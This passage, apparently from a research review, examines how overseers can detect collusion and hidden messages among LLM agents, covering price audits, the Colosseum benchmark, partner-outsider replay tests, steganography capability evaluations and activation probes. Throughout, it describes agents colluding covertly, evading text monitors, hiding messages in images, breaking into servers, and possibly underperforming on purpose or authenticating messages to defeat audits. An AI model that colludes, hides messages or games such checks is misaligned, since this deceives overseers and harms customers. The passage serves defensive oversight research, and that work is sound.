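Garra also compared remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate pricing above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to the Nash price under the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Adding a new competitor worked best. Neither the damages nor the new competitor requires anyone to detect a message.

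Fines based on prices can thus deter colluders that a text monitor can't. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that collusion brings in an extra 5 and the fine is 20. Even colluders with a perfect hiding scheme will be deterred if their chance of being fined is more than 25 percentage points higher than that of honest sellers.

### What Colosseum measures

Agents also collude in tasks that don't involve prices. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing such collusion, measures how well agents do at cooperative tasks such as transferring hospital patients, allocating software work and scheduling meetings. Each task has a known scoring rule, and the team's score is the sum of its members' rewards. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* attributes a statistical method to Colosseum that the Colosseum paper does not describe.

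In Colosseum, an agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by acting differently while every other agent acted the same. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. If two suspects each missed out on 2 points and the other agents missed out on 6 on average, the coalition advantage is 4. The warning sign is low regret among the suspects and high regret among everyone else, whereas in an audit of prices high regret is suspicious.

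Separately, a language model rates the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, so the researchers can compare what the agents write with what they do.

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel that the rest of the team couldn't read. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the coalition advantage increased in 15 of 19 models. Without that instruction, it increased in 11 of 19, while the rating of the conversations rose by a point or more in only two. The researchers interpret this as hidden collusion that appears in the agents' actions but not in their words.

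The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself, because it includes any increase, however small, and 19 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of that opportunity from the effect of secrecy.

The difference between what agents say and what they do is still useful to an overseer. Across the models, the coalition advantage had little relationship to the ratings of the conversations. Some agents made plans to collude in their messages but often didn't act on them, so a text monitor would have raised an alarm about collusion that did little or no damage.

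Colosseum also shows how an overseer who tracks only the team's total reward can miss collusion. In the hospital task, the researchers told some colluders to benefit themselves without changing that total. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage, while the team as a whole did about as well as an honest one.

Applying the method outside a laboratory would be difficult. The auditor has to know which agents might be colluding and needs a scoring rule that can be split between them. Agents doing open-ended research, for example, rarely have such a rule. The tasks are also short, so the method does not yet cover plans that take a long time to produce results.

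### Late evidence and innocent explanations

Evidence from outcomes arrives after the agents have acted. This may be acceptable for a price cartel, because the overcharge builds up gradually and a regulator can order the sellers to repay it. Still, Fish and colleagues' 300 rounds would take ten months if the sellers changed their prices once a day, and customers would overpay in the meantime.

Waiting for the outcome is much worse if the harm is sudden or permanent. Nobody can make an insurer forget a diagnosis, and the insurer may use it in decisions that the overseer never sees. In the attack on Hugging Face, the outcome was the break-in itself, and the agents' messages contained working credentials about 19 hours before it. Schroeder de Witt warns that checking for downstream effects helps only if they become visible in time to prevent harm.

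Checking outcomes therefore often comes too late in the cases where a limit on bits protects people least. Designers then have to restrict what agents can know or do. For example, a hospital can keep diagnoses from an agent that only schedules appointments, and a lender can require a person to approve every refusal.

Outcomes can also look collusive for innocent reasons. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week, without needing any agreement, because demand is higher. Calibrated regret allows for this because it tests whether each price was a good response to the circumstances in which the seller used it.

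Poor learning can raise prices too. Hartline and colleagues cite Abada and Lambin, who found that seemingly collusive prices could arise because algorithms had not explored enough alternatives. Such a seller would have high regret without colluding, so failing the audit does not prove collusion. Hartline and colleagues respond that good pricing algorithms exist and that regulators can reasonably expect sellers to use one. A failed audit may be enough reason for a platform to act, since customers pay the same high price either way, but it would not justify accusing the agents of conspiracy.

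### What a perfect text monitor would miss

A text monitor can also miss collusion when agents don't use their messages to collude. Denamganaï tested this with sellers in a simulated auction. Two of them had instructions that tied their bonuses to their combined profit, and one sent only neutral remarks about the market. A monitor that read only that seller's remarks found no collusion in any of the ten markets. Denamganaï's replay test, which looks for hidden codes by checking how agents react to reworded messages, also found nothing because the messages contained no code.

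A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged all ten of these markets, but it also flagged nine of the ten markets where no seller was instructed to collude. The sellers there had talked openly about price floors. Denamganaï counts these nine flags as false alarms, though such talk could itself be an attempt to collude.

The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment exchanged no messages, yet GPT-5.2 agents priced 22% above the competitive level. Even if the undetectability theorems were false and a monitor could decode every hidden message, it would have had nothing to read. Limiting the agents' channel to zero bits would have made no difference either, because they saw each other's prices, which a market can't easily hide. In a market with two or three sellers, reading messages may therefore be unable to stop collusion for reasons that have nothing to do with steganography.

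Hidden messages matter more when agents can't coordinate without them. The experiments with four and five sellers suggest that silent collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows, so a larger cartel would have more reason to communicate. Agents that meet only once have no price history to learn from, and agents that want to pass on a password or a diagnosis have to communicate it in some way.

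## Comparing how a partner and an outsider react to the same message

A hidden message is worth sending only if it changes what the receiver does. If a remark about steady sales hides an instruction to raise the price of a coffee grinder, the colluding seller has to act on it, while any other seller would take the remark as news. An overseer can therefore look for hidden messages without decoding them, by showing the same text to the partner and to an outsider (an agent of similar ability that lacks the private code) and comparing how they react.

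Two research projects have turned this comparison into a test. Anwar and colleagues measure how much more a message helps the partner than the outsider at a task the overseer chooses. Denamganaï measures how much more the partner's own actions change than the outsider's when someone rewords the message.

### Usable information

Shannon's information theory measures what a message reveals to a reader with unlimited ability. By that measure, an encrypted price list can contain as much information about prices as a plain one. Anwar and colleagues need a measure that depends on the reader, so they adapt Xu and colleagues' idea of usable information, which counts only what a particular kind of reader can use.

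Let *X* be what the reader already has, *Z* the message and *Y* the right answer to some task. The overseer picks a way to score answers, such as one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Let *U*(*Y* | *X*) be the highest average score that this kind of reader can reach from *X* alone, and *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) the highest it can reach with the message as well. The usable information in the message is the difference:

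*I*(*Z* → *Y*) = *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*(*Y* | *X*).

Usable information can't be negative, because a reader can always ignore the message. Unlike Shannon's measure, it can grow when someone processes the message. For example, a reader who knows only English gets no usable information from a French message but gets some from an English translation.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues define the steganographic gap as the partner's usable information minus the outsider's. Suppose an overseer asks both agents to predict which of two equally likely prices the first seller will charge tomorrow. Without the seller's remark, each is right 50% of the time. With it, the partner is right 90% of the time. The outsider is right 60% of the time, because news about demand is a weak clue for anybody. The remark raises the partner's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the outsider's by 10,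 so the gap is 30 points.

The normalised gap divides this difference by the partner's gain, which gives 30/40, or 0.75. The outsider cannot use three quarters of what the partner can use. An overseer should look at both the difference and the normalised gap, because gains of 4 points for the partner and 1 point for the outsider would also give 0.75, although the remark would then hardly matter. The normalised gap is at most 1, and it is negative if the outsider gains more than the partner.

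The gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on its length in bits. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles whether to raise the price, while a thousand bits irrelevant to the task produce none. The measure therefore suits the case that worried Schroeder de Witt, in which strategic agents do great harm through a tiny channel. A harmless hidden mark, such as a developer's watermark, produces no gap because it doesn't help anyone set a price, even if a statistical detector can find it.

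The normalised gap is formally linked to Cachin's definition. Suppose the task is to say whether a message has hidden content, half of messages do, and the partner always knows. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap is then 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between honest messages and messages with hidden content. For the seller that uses its favourite phrasing 60% of the time, TV is 0.35. The best possible outsider is right 67.5% of the time, which is 17.5 points better than guessing, while the partner is 50 points better, so the normalised gap is 0.65. Under perfect security the outsider does no better than guessing and the gap is 1. No colluder would help an overseer with this task, so a real audit needs a task that the partner has some other reason to do well.

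### Experiments with simulated codes

Anwar and colleagues judged that current models had only rudimentary abilities to hide their reasoning, so they simulated hidden reasoning. Most of their experiments had no second agent. One model wrote out its reasoning and later answered a question with that reasoning in its context. The outsider was another model that received the same text.

In the simplest experiment, in which the model hid nothing, the researchers scrambled a growing share of the words in the outsider's copy and left the partner's copy alone. When the same model played both parts, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. This confirms that the measure behaves sensibly, but it is little evidence of whether the measure can detect a real code.

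A more realistic experiment used a puzzle in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. The researchers trained one version of a small model to reason in plain words and two to reason in code words, with codebooks of different sizes.

| Partner | Outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger codebook | No code | 0.92 |
| Larger codebook | Smaller codebook | 0.29 |
| Smaller codebook | No code | 0.70 |
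| Any version | The same version | About 0 |

In the first row, the reasoning raised the partner's accuracy by 52 percentage points and, given the normalised gap of 0.92, the outsider's by only about 4. The second and third rows are harder to explain, because the outsider was missing two code words in both, yet one gap is more than twice the other. An overseer therefore can't infer an outsider's strength from what the outsider has been taught, and has to measure it.

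In another experiment, a poor choice of outsider made the result misleading. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about a secret input, then asked other models to recover the secret from the text. After the most training, the normalised gap was 0.20 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the outsider and 1.00 with GPT-5, a stronger model. The 1.00 mostly reflects GPT-5 not trying, rather than the cipher hiding everything from it. GPT-5 frequently returned an empty answer, perhaps because its safety training discourages it from working on enciphered text. The smaller GPT-5-mini did sometimes answer, and its gap was 0.35.

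The outsider's effort also affects the gap. When the researchers made the outsider reason for longer about the coin puzzle, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. An audit that allows the outsider only a quick look will therefore overstate how much a message hides.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of task. In a test on mathematical and scientific questions, the researchers scrambled the words of the reasoning but left the numbers legible. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were enough, but rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, which depended on the words.

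The gap can also serve as a training target. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coded reasoning, rewarding it for shrinking the gap and penalising it if the partner's answers got worse. It nearly closed the gap by making the reasoning usable to the outsider rather than spoiling it for the partner. A paraphraser trained without the reward for shrinking the gap did not achieve this. The successful paraphraser was trained and tested on the same code, so it may not help against an unfamiliar one.

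The experiment closest to communication between agents used loan applications. One model learned, as separate tasks, to write summaries with the applicant's nationality hidden in them and to decide loans from such summaries. Nationality determined the right decision, and without it nobody could be right more than about 70% of the time. The researchers tried six codes, two based on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning. The partner was right every time. The outsider, which had trained on ordinary summaries, was right 48% to 74% of the time depending on the code, a gap of 27 to 52 percentage points.

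Part of the largest of those gaps came from the outsider's unfamiliarity with the style of the coded summaries. They were longer and more hedged than the ones it knew, and it reacted by approving loans regardless of the applicant's finances. When the researchers let it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. The remaining gap is real, but an overseer who relied only on the first measurement would have overstated the problem by half.

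### Rewording a message and replaying the prompt

The steganographic gap measures what an agent can do with a message when an overseer asks it to, but an agent might be able to decode a message and never act on it. Researchers who study how artificial agents develop languages distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender knows, from positive listening, where the receiver behaves differently because of the message. Showing that two agents are colluding requires evidence of both.

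Deleting a message to test whether the receiver uses it can mislead, because deletion also puts the receiver in an unfamiliar situation. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. In one test on arithmetic problems, the messages lowered a small model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point, as if the channel did nothing. The researchers then swapped in messages about other problems. They found that receiving any message lowered accuracy by about 6 points, while the content specific to the problem raised it by about 5.

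Denamganaï's test, Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, therefore keeps a message in place and changes only its wording. The idea comes from Denamganaï's earlier *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which found little sign of a private convention between two models that had trained together. The newer test works on the records of a finished run.

1. The overseer takes a prompt that the partner actually received, including the speaker's message, and collects several fresh replies to it.
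2. A language model rewords the message while keeping its meaning, and the overseer collects replies to the edited prompt.
3. The overseer repeats both steps with an outsider. This is a new copy of the partner's model with the same role and the same public history, but without the partner's private instructions, private channel or notes.
4. The overseer compares how far each agent's actions shifted.

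The shift is the total variation distance between the agent's actions before and after the rewording, averaged over many turns. For a listener *L*, write it as PL(*L*). The test result is then

PL(partner) − PL(outsider).

Suppose the partner lowers its price in four of five replies to the original message and in one of five replies to the reworded one, and holds its price in the rest. The distance between the two sets of replies is 0.6. Some of that may be chance, since even two sets of replies to an identical message will differ a little. Denamganaï estimates this noise separately for each agent and subtracts it. If the partner's noise is 0.1, its corrected shift is 0.5. If the outsider's corrected shift is 0.02, the difference between the two agents is 0.48.

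### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran the test in the simulated auction where the two text monitors had failed. It is a double auction, in which sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids. Three sellers and three buyers traded for ten hours. Each seller could send one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour. All the agents ran on DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, but a script wrote one seller's messages. That seller and one other were the suspected pair.

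Each of the five conditions had ten markets. In one condition, no agent had instructions to collude. In the other four, the pair had bonuses tied to their combined profit. Their messages were neutral in the first of these, openly stated the speaker's intention in the second, carried a private code in the third, and in the fourth combined the code with a stated intention that agreed with it in some hours and contradicted it in others. Denamganaï replayed 40 hours for each row of the table below.

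| Condition | Partner's shift minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 (same markets as next row) |
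| Code, stated intention contradicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 (same markets as previous row) |

The replay test separated the markets with a code from those without one, but the two text monitors did not. One monitor read only the scripted seller's messages and answered "no" in all 50 markets, even where the seller announced what it would do. The other flagged 44 of the 50 but never named the colluding pair, and it raised the fewest alarms in the markets where the pair relied on the code alone. A better monitor might have made more use of the open talk about price floors in these markets. But the scripted remarks had the same distribution with the code as with the neutral messages, so no monitor could have used the remarks alone to tell those two conditions apart.

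The difference came entirely from the partner. In a first analysis of the markets with only a code, rewording shifted the partner's actions by 0.62 and the outsider's by 0.00. The outsider's result may partly reflect that it raised its price in 89% of its replies to unedited messages, which left it little room to react. To check this, Denamganaï measured each agent's moves against its own usual price instead of the partner's last one. The results were similar, between 0.39 and 0.64 with a code and between −0.05 and 0.05 without one. The outsider also reacted slightly when the speaker stated its intention openly, so it wasn't ignoring the messages, though by the main measure this effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

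This was an easy case because the researcher gave the pair their code, the code was in use every hour, rewording reliably destroyed it, and the agents did not know that anyone would test them. The experiment shows that once a partner follows such a code, an overseer can detect this without knowing the code. It doesn't show that an AI speaker would invent a code or could keep it secret, because a script wrote the messages.

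### Why the theorems do not apply

The undetectability theorems limit what any rule applied to the text can detect. The replay tests instead give the same text to different readers, or different wordings to the same reader, and look at what the reader does. The reader's action depends on the key as well as the message, so those limits don't cover these tests. The overseer doesn't have to find the key, because the partner already has it during the replay.

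An overseer who only watches the partner's actions could learn nothing, so it matters that the overseer can also change the message. Suppose a seller has two equally common ways to report steady sales. A fresh key bit, known only to the seller and its partner, decides each time which wording means "raise the price" and which means "hold". Over a long record, each wording comes before as many rises as holds, so the messages and the actions look unrelated. But if the overseer replays a single prompt, with the key still in it, and switches the wording, a partner that raised its price the first time holds it the second time, while an outsider does the same thing both times.

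*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) uses a purely statistical test of whether agents' choices in simple games depend on the numbers that other agents send them. It compares the strength of this link with the strength measured after shuffling the messages between runs. The agents' decisions were linked to numbers that other agents had generated, but not to random noise presented in the same way. The method needs only logs and can catch a code whose meaning stays the same, but it would miss the sellers with the fresh key bit.

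The replay can still help despite Pandey and colleagues' proof that watching a fixed receiver adds nothing, because the overseer doesn't know the receiver's responses in advance and runs the replay to learn them.

### What the overseer has to be able to replay

Anwar and colleagues name three conditions for their approach. The overseer must be able to intercept and replay a message, evaluate the response in a setting where it does no damage, and see the effect of the hidden content before the audit ends.

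A single developer that runs all the agents can usually meet the first condition, but it is harder to meet for two shops from different firms. Denamganaï's test does not require access to a model's weights, but it does require the prompts that the partner received, which may include the firm's private instructions and the agent's notes.

Replays also don't always reproduce the agent's original behavior. In the auction, the most common reply to an unedited prompt matched the logged action in 84% of hours in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. The match would presumably be worse for agents that browse the web or operate tools, because the overseer can't always restore what the agent saw. For example, if an agent broke into a company's servers, the overseer couldn't safely let it do so again and would have to build a convincing imitation of those servers.

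An audit can miss a code if it leaves out relevant context. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message may show no gap between the partner and the outsider in an audit, but a positive gap once the overseer adds one more fact about the situation. For instance, a hidden bit might tell the partner whether to move its price with or against that day's wholesale cost. If the audit leaves out the wholesale cost, even the partner can't tell whether to raise or lower its price, so it gains as little from the message as the outsider does.

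A delayed reaction has the same effect. A remark in October might tell the partner to raise its prices in December, and the partner would behave normally in every replay of October's prompts. Anwar and colleagues regard this as the main security weakness of their method. An overseer could extend the replay or ask the agent about its plans, but each extra step makes the test less like what the agent really did.

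The number of replies needed to test each message limits how much an overseer can check. In the later markets, Denamganaï collected 46 replies for every message tested, counting both agents and all the controls. At that rate, testing the roughly 63,000 messages on the OpenAI agents' board would take about 2.9 million replies. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening messages with cheap statistical methods first and saving their test for the suspicious ones. That works against clumsy codes, but if the hiding is perfect, the screen is no better than random selection. Outcomes are a better guide to which messages to test. For example, a platform could replay the messages of sellers whose prices stay above the competitive level.

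Even then, the comparison can miss rare messages. The pair in the auction used its code every hour, so any sample of hours would contain it. If a pair hides something in only one remark in a hundred, a random sample of 40 remarks has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Even if it does, a single strong reaction among 40 would barely move the average.

### Finding a comparable outsider

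An outsider that is less capable than the partner will produce false alarms. Anwar and colleagues prove this with an open but noisy signal. A reader who interprets it sensibly is right 69% of the time, while a reader who always gives the same answer is right half the time, and the difference counts as a gap even though the signal has no hidden content. An overseer also can't assume that two capable models are interchangeable. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) sends identical messages to several models and attributes the differences in their responses to architecture, training and configuration together. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several outsiders of different strengths. A gap that remains with the strongest outsider is better evidence of a code.

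Shared experience can also produce a gap. The OpenAI agents didn't try to hide what they said on their message board, but an outsider without their shared context would have got less out of the messages. The steganographic gap can't distinguish a secret code from ordinary shorthand between colleagues. Rewording should be less prone to this error, since a partner who knows what "the usual order" means will probably also understand "the normal order". But Denamganaï has not yet tested harmless shorthand.

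The opposite mistake is to choose an outsider that is too similar to the partner. Denamganaï's outsider is a copy of the partner's model, which keeps the comparison fair but means the outsider shares anything the model learned in training. If a code is built into the model's weights, the copy will follow it too, and the difference between the two agents will shrink. The cipher experiment may be an example, as GPT-4.1 outsiders recovered much of what a retrained GPT-4.1 had enciphered. An overseer should therefore check how much rewording a message shifts each agent's behaviour before subtracting one shift from the other. If both shifts are large, something in the wording matters, even if the difference between them is zero.

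Denamganaï proposes using a series of outsiders to find out where a code comes from. One would also get a summary of the pair's past exchanges, and another would run on a different company's model. If the difference between the partner's and the outsider's reactions disappears once the outsider knows the history, the pair probably developed the convention in those exchanges. If it grows when the outsider runs on another model, the convention probably lies in the shared weights. No experiment has tried this yet, but it could help monitors at least narrow down the source of a convention. Schroeder de Witt argues that an observer generally can't predict or reproduce the conventions that trained agents learn.

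### Codes carried by meaning

The rewording test can't detect a code that depends on what a message means, because paraphrasing keeps the meaning and the partner reacts the same way to every phrasing. Denamganaï proves that the test result is exactly zero whenever the paraphraser is ideal and both listeners respond only to meaning.

The steganographic gap does not have this blind spot. In the loan experiment, the two codes carried by meaning produced gaps of 48 and 28 percentage points, and both largely survived paraphrasing. An overseer who can specify a suitable task should therefore measure the gap as well. Without such a task, the rewording test has the advantage, because it uses whatever task the partner was already doing.

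Neither test detects a signal that everyone can read. In another version of the loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write gloomy summaries for applicants of one nationality and favourable ones for another. An untrained outsider decided the loans from these summaries as accurately as the trained model did, at 88%, so there was no positive gap. The summaries still conveyed information about nationality that should not have influenced the decision. Someone reading the summaries would discover this by comparing their tone across the two groups.

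An overseer has to choose which tasks to audit, and Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message will show no gap between the partner and an outsider on any of them. This is a much weaker impossibility result than provable undetectability, because the hidden content has to be useless for every task on the list. If the list includes predicting a partner's next price, a message that escapes detection can't help the partner predict it, at least in the context that the overseer replays. Adding tasks can only shrink the set of messages that escape.

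### Agents that expect a replay

An agent that recognises an audit might deliberately underuse a message so that it seems to gain no more from it than an outsider does. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than failing an ordinary test on purpose. An agent that ignored the message entirely would look suspicious, so it has to imitate an outsider's performance without knowing how good the outsider is. The overseer can keep the outsider's identity secret or use several outsiders at once. The argument is plausible, but they have not tested it against an agent that tries to deceive the audit this way.

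In the rewording test, an unedited prompt looks the same to the partner in a replay as it did the first time, so a partner with no other clue can't behave well only when someone is checking. The edited prompt is more vulnerable. Denamganaï warns that agents could defeat the test by authenticating their messages, so that a partner would know when someone had altered one. Authentication might not be enough by itself, though. The partner could reject the altered message, but it would no longer have the instruction, and the unedited replay would still show it acting on that instruction. The danger is greater if the same instruction also appears in earlier messages, because Denamganaï's test edits only the latest one. Rewording the whole history would fix this, but the more that is reworded, the less the replays resemble the original conversation.

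Neither research team has run its test on agents that knew about the test and had a reason to pass. If such an agent can control its behaviour well enough to look like an outsider, the overseer will have to examine something the agent controls less easily, such as the model's activations.

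## Testing agents for the ability to hide messages and the intent to collude

An overseer who can't detect hidden messages can still try to find out whether an agent is able to send them and whether it intends to. Developers can test the ability before they release a model by telling it to hide messages and counting how many get through. The result is direct evidence on whether capable agents can use undetectable schemes, which is the second step of the pessimistic argument. Once the agents are at work, an overseer with access to their activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes) can look there for signs of intent to collude.

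### What a test of ability has to measure

To exchange hidden instructions, two sellers must be able to agree on a code, one must be able to encode the instruction in a remark and get it past the monitor, and the other must be able to decode it.

An evaluation should score encoding, decoding, agreement on a code and evasion of the monitor separately, because a single success rate doesn't show which one failed. A pair of agents might encode correctly 80% of the time, decode correctly 90% of the time, settle on the same code half the time and escape the monitor 70% of the time. If these successes are independent, a hidden instruction gets through about 25% of the time. If the pair also had a private channel in which to agree on a code, the figure would double to about 50%. An overseer who knew only the 25% figure would not realise that denying the pair such a channel had halved their success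 rate.

Motwani and colleagues published an early evaluation of this kind in 2024, with separate tests for single models and for groups. They also listed what each kind of scheme requires. Agents that use the cruder method, hiding a message by altering an existing text, need only agree on a set of symbols and on how to encode and decode. Agents that use a perfectly secure scheme must also share a secret key and know the model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. They also need four abilities that the cruder method doesn't require, such as working out the model's own word probabilities. A model that does well with the cruder method may therefore be far from able to carry out the schemes that the theorems describe.

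Motwani and colleagues found that newer models were improving faster at hiding messages than equally capable models were at overseeing them. Their evaluation also included ways to handle refusals, since a model that declines to hide a message would otherwise look like one that can't.

Training can bring out more ability than prompting does. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained to hide messages in its summaries from a monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score, called undetected accuracy, combined how well the messages got across with how well they escaped detection. Training raised it by about 20% for three-bit messages, and by less in other cases. Both models are much weaker than current ones, but the experiment is a reason to test a model after some training as well as before.

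### Sentences hidden in pictures

Current models can hide and recover messages without agreeing on a code beforehand, at least in images. In October 2026, Bryan Chan and three other researchers from a Singapore AI safety fellowship reported a test of two leading models. According to Clubic's *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, they gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short sentences in fifteen languages and told it to hide each one in an ordinary-looking picture, without saying how. A second session of the same model received only a screenshot of each picture and had to work out whether it held a message and what the message was. The researchers also ran the test across companies, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

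| Model that hid the sentences | Model that looked for them | Sentences recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Another session of Fable 5.1 | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | 42 of 50 (84%) |

With only 50 pictures, a difference of five could easily be chance. Still, another company's model did at least as well as a copy of the sender, so two shops would not need to run their agents on the same model. The pictures also hid a lot of content. One of the sentences had 34 letters, and a free choice among 26 letters carries 4.7 bits, so a picture like that could hold about 160 bits, or eight of the sellers' 20-bit instructions.

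The study did not test whether the messages could escape a capable monitor, and there is reason to think many could not. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that neither model invented a new method of encoding and that both relied on familiar ones such as Morse code. That is presumably why a stranger could read the messages, and an overseer who runs the same model can read them too. An outsider would gain about as much from these pictures as a partner does, so the steganographic gap would be close to zero. The pictures are therefore not examples of the undetectable schemes in the theorems.

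The model looking for messages had one advantage over an ordinary reader, because it knew that a picture might contain one. Clubic cites a report that a member of the public had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra found the sentence in one of the pictures. An overseer would therefore have to tell its model to search, and would also have to measure how often the model reports messages in pictures that contain none.

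The researchers had trouble spotting the hidden sentences, but they don't consider the technique an immediate danger. The model that recovered the sentences wrote code to measure the pictures, and the researchers say the decoding is obvious to anyone who monitors the model's tool calls.

The researchers also told the models to hide messages or to look for hidden ones. According to Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026), they stressed that their results do not show models communicating secretly on their own.

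### What a developer can conclude from a test

Failing such tests is weak evidence of inability, which is a problem for any developer who plans to release only models that fail them. A model that recognises the test may hold back, and one that refuses to take part may still be able to do the task. Even a willing model may fail because it needs a hint, as Fable and Astra did until someone asked the right questions. A measured success rate is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

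Tools can also supply an ability that the model lacks. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rippin and colleagues showing that language models can carry out secure schemes when they have a coding environment and resources that help them coordinate. Testing a model without tools would then underestimate the agent that a customer builds from it, so developers should test agents with the tools they will have in use. Tools also give an overseer some help, because running a program usually leaves a record that ordinary writing does not.

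The choice of partner matters too. If agents built on ten different models can meet on a platform, they can form 55 pairings of models, counting pairs of the same model. A developer that tests its model only with other copies of that model covers one of the ten pairings that include it.

A pass is also hard to act on because developers can't easily remove the ability to hide messages without damaging skills customers want, such as writing programs, following a convention and working out a pattern in a picture. Most agents that have the ability may never use it. If nearly every capable model passes, the test no longer helps an overseer decide which agents to distrust. It can still show which restriction matters most, such as denying agents a private channel.

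### Probing several agents at once

In a project supervised by Schroeder de Witt, Rose and colleagues look for collusion in the agents' activations while the agents work. They mainly use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from colluding and honest agents. Training finds the direction *d* in activation space that best separates the two groups. An agent with activations *z* then gets the score *s* = *z* · *d*, and a higher score means that its activations look more like a colluder's.

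Collusion involves a group, so the researchers also need a way to combine the scores. One method, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, assumes that two of four agents collude, and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2, Peak Suspicion gives 2.0 and Deception Split gives 1.8 − 0 = 1.8. A third method, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are instead of using the scores. Rose and colleagues found no method that worked best everywhere and know of no proof that one exists.

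They tested the methods on NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks they built. In its main part, a committee of four agents has to choose between two options. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law, and the researchers ran each one with and without collusion. In the colluding runs, they told some of the agents to steer the vote towards the worse option without being noticed, and let them confer in private beforehand. When they trained on 16 fields and tested on the remaining one, they reached an AUC of 1.00 with all four open models they tried.

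The blackjack experiment tested hidden messages. One agent kept track of the cards and another placed large bets, while two honest agents played at the same table. The researchers instructed the pair to collude and gave them a private channel before each session, where they agreed on a new code for the next eight hands. As Clubic points out, the agents invented the codes but did not decide to cheat. Monitors that read only the conversation at the table generally failed to tell the colluding sessions from the honest ones. The probes had not been trained on card games, yet the best method for each model had an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. These figures suggest that an overseer with access to the pair's activations could have detected the collusion even if their remarks had looked perfectly ordinary.

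### New scenarios and strict thresholds

The probes did worse on tasks that resembled sabotage more than a committee vote. Colluders in these tasks approved bad code, talked up a stock, slanted the news or planted false documents in a shared knowledge base. The scores were still well above chance, but when Rose and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs.

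Even that comparison includes only 36 honest runs of these tasks, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of 2.8%. A threshold that none of those runs crosses could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%, or about 14% for the 20 honest blackjack sessions. An overseer that checks thousands of conversations a day needs a much more reliable estimate before it can use such a threshold.

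Probes trained on agents told to collude may also miss agents that start colluding on their own. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on a task that Shi and colleagues designed, in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work. A bug kept the agents from sending enough of the work for a proper check, but some accepted it anyway. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five methods did no better than chance, and the other two had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.73.

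It isn't clear how much of this was collusion. Agents stated reasoning about it in only two of the 229 rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that some agents may have judged badly. A probe for collusion should ignore careless agents, so it could have been right not to flag some of these rounds.

### Receiving an instruction and acting on it

In every NARCBench scenario, the colluders had an instruction to collude and the honest agents had none. A probe could therefore do very well by recognising the instruction, without detecting what an agent had decided. Such a probe might flag an innocent seller that received a price-fixing proposal from a rival and turned it down.

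Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Most of their committees ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and had three to eight members. They trained one probe by the NARCBench method and another with the refusers among its honest examples. For a third, they gave agents the instruction, told them joining was their own decision, and trained the probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused.

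| Probe | Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench method | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| Trained with refusers as honest examples | Colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| Trained with refusers as honest examples | The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents' own choices | Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | 0.98 |
| Trained on agents' own choices | Colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

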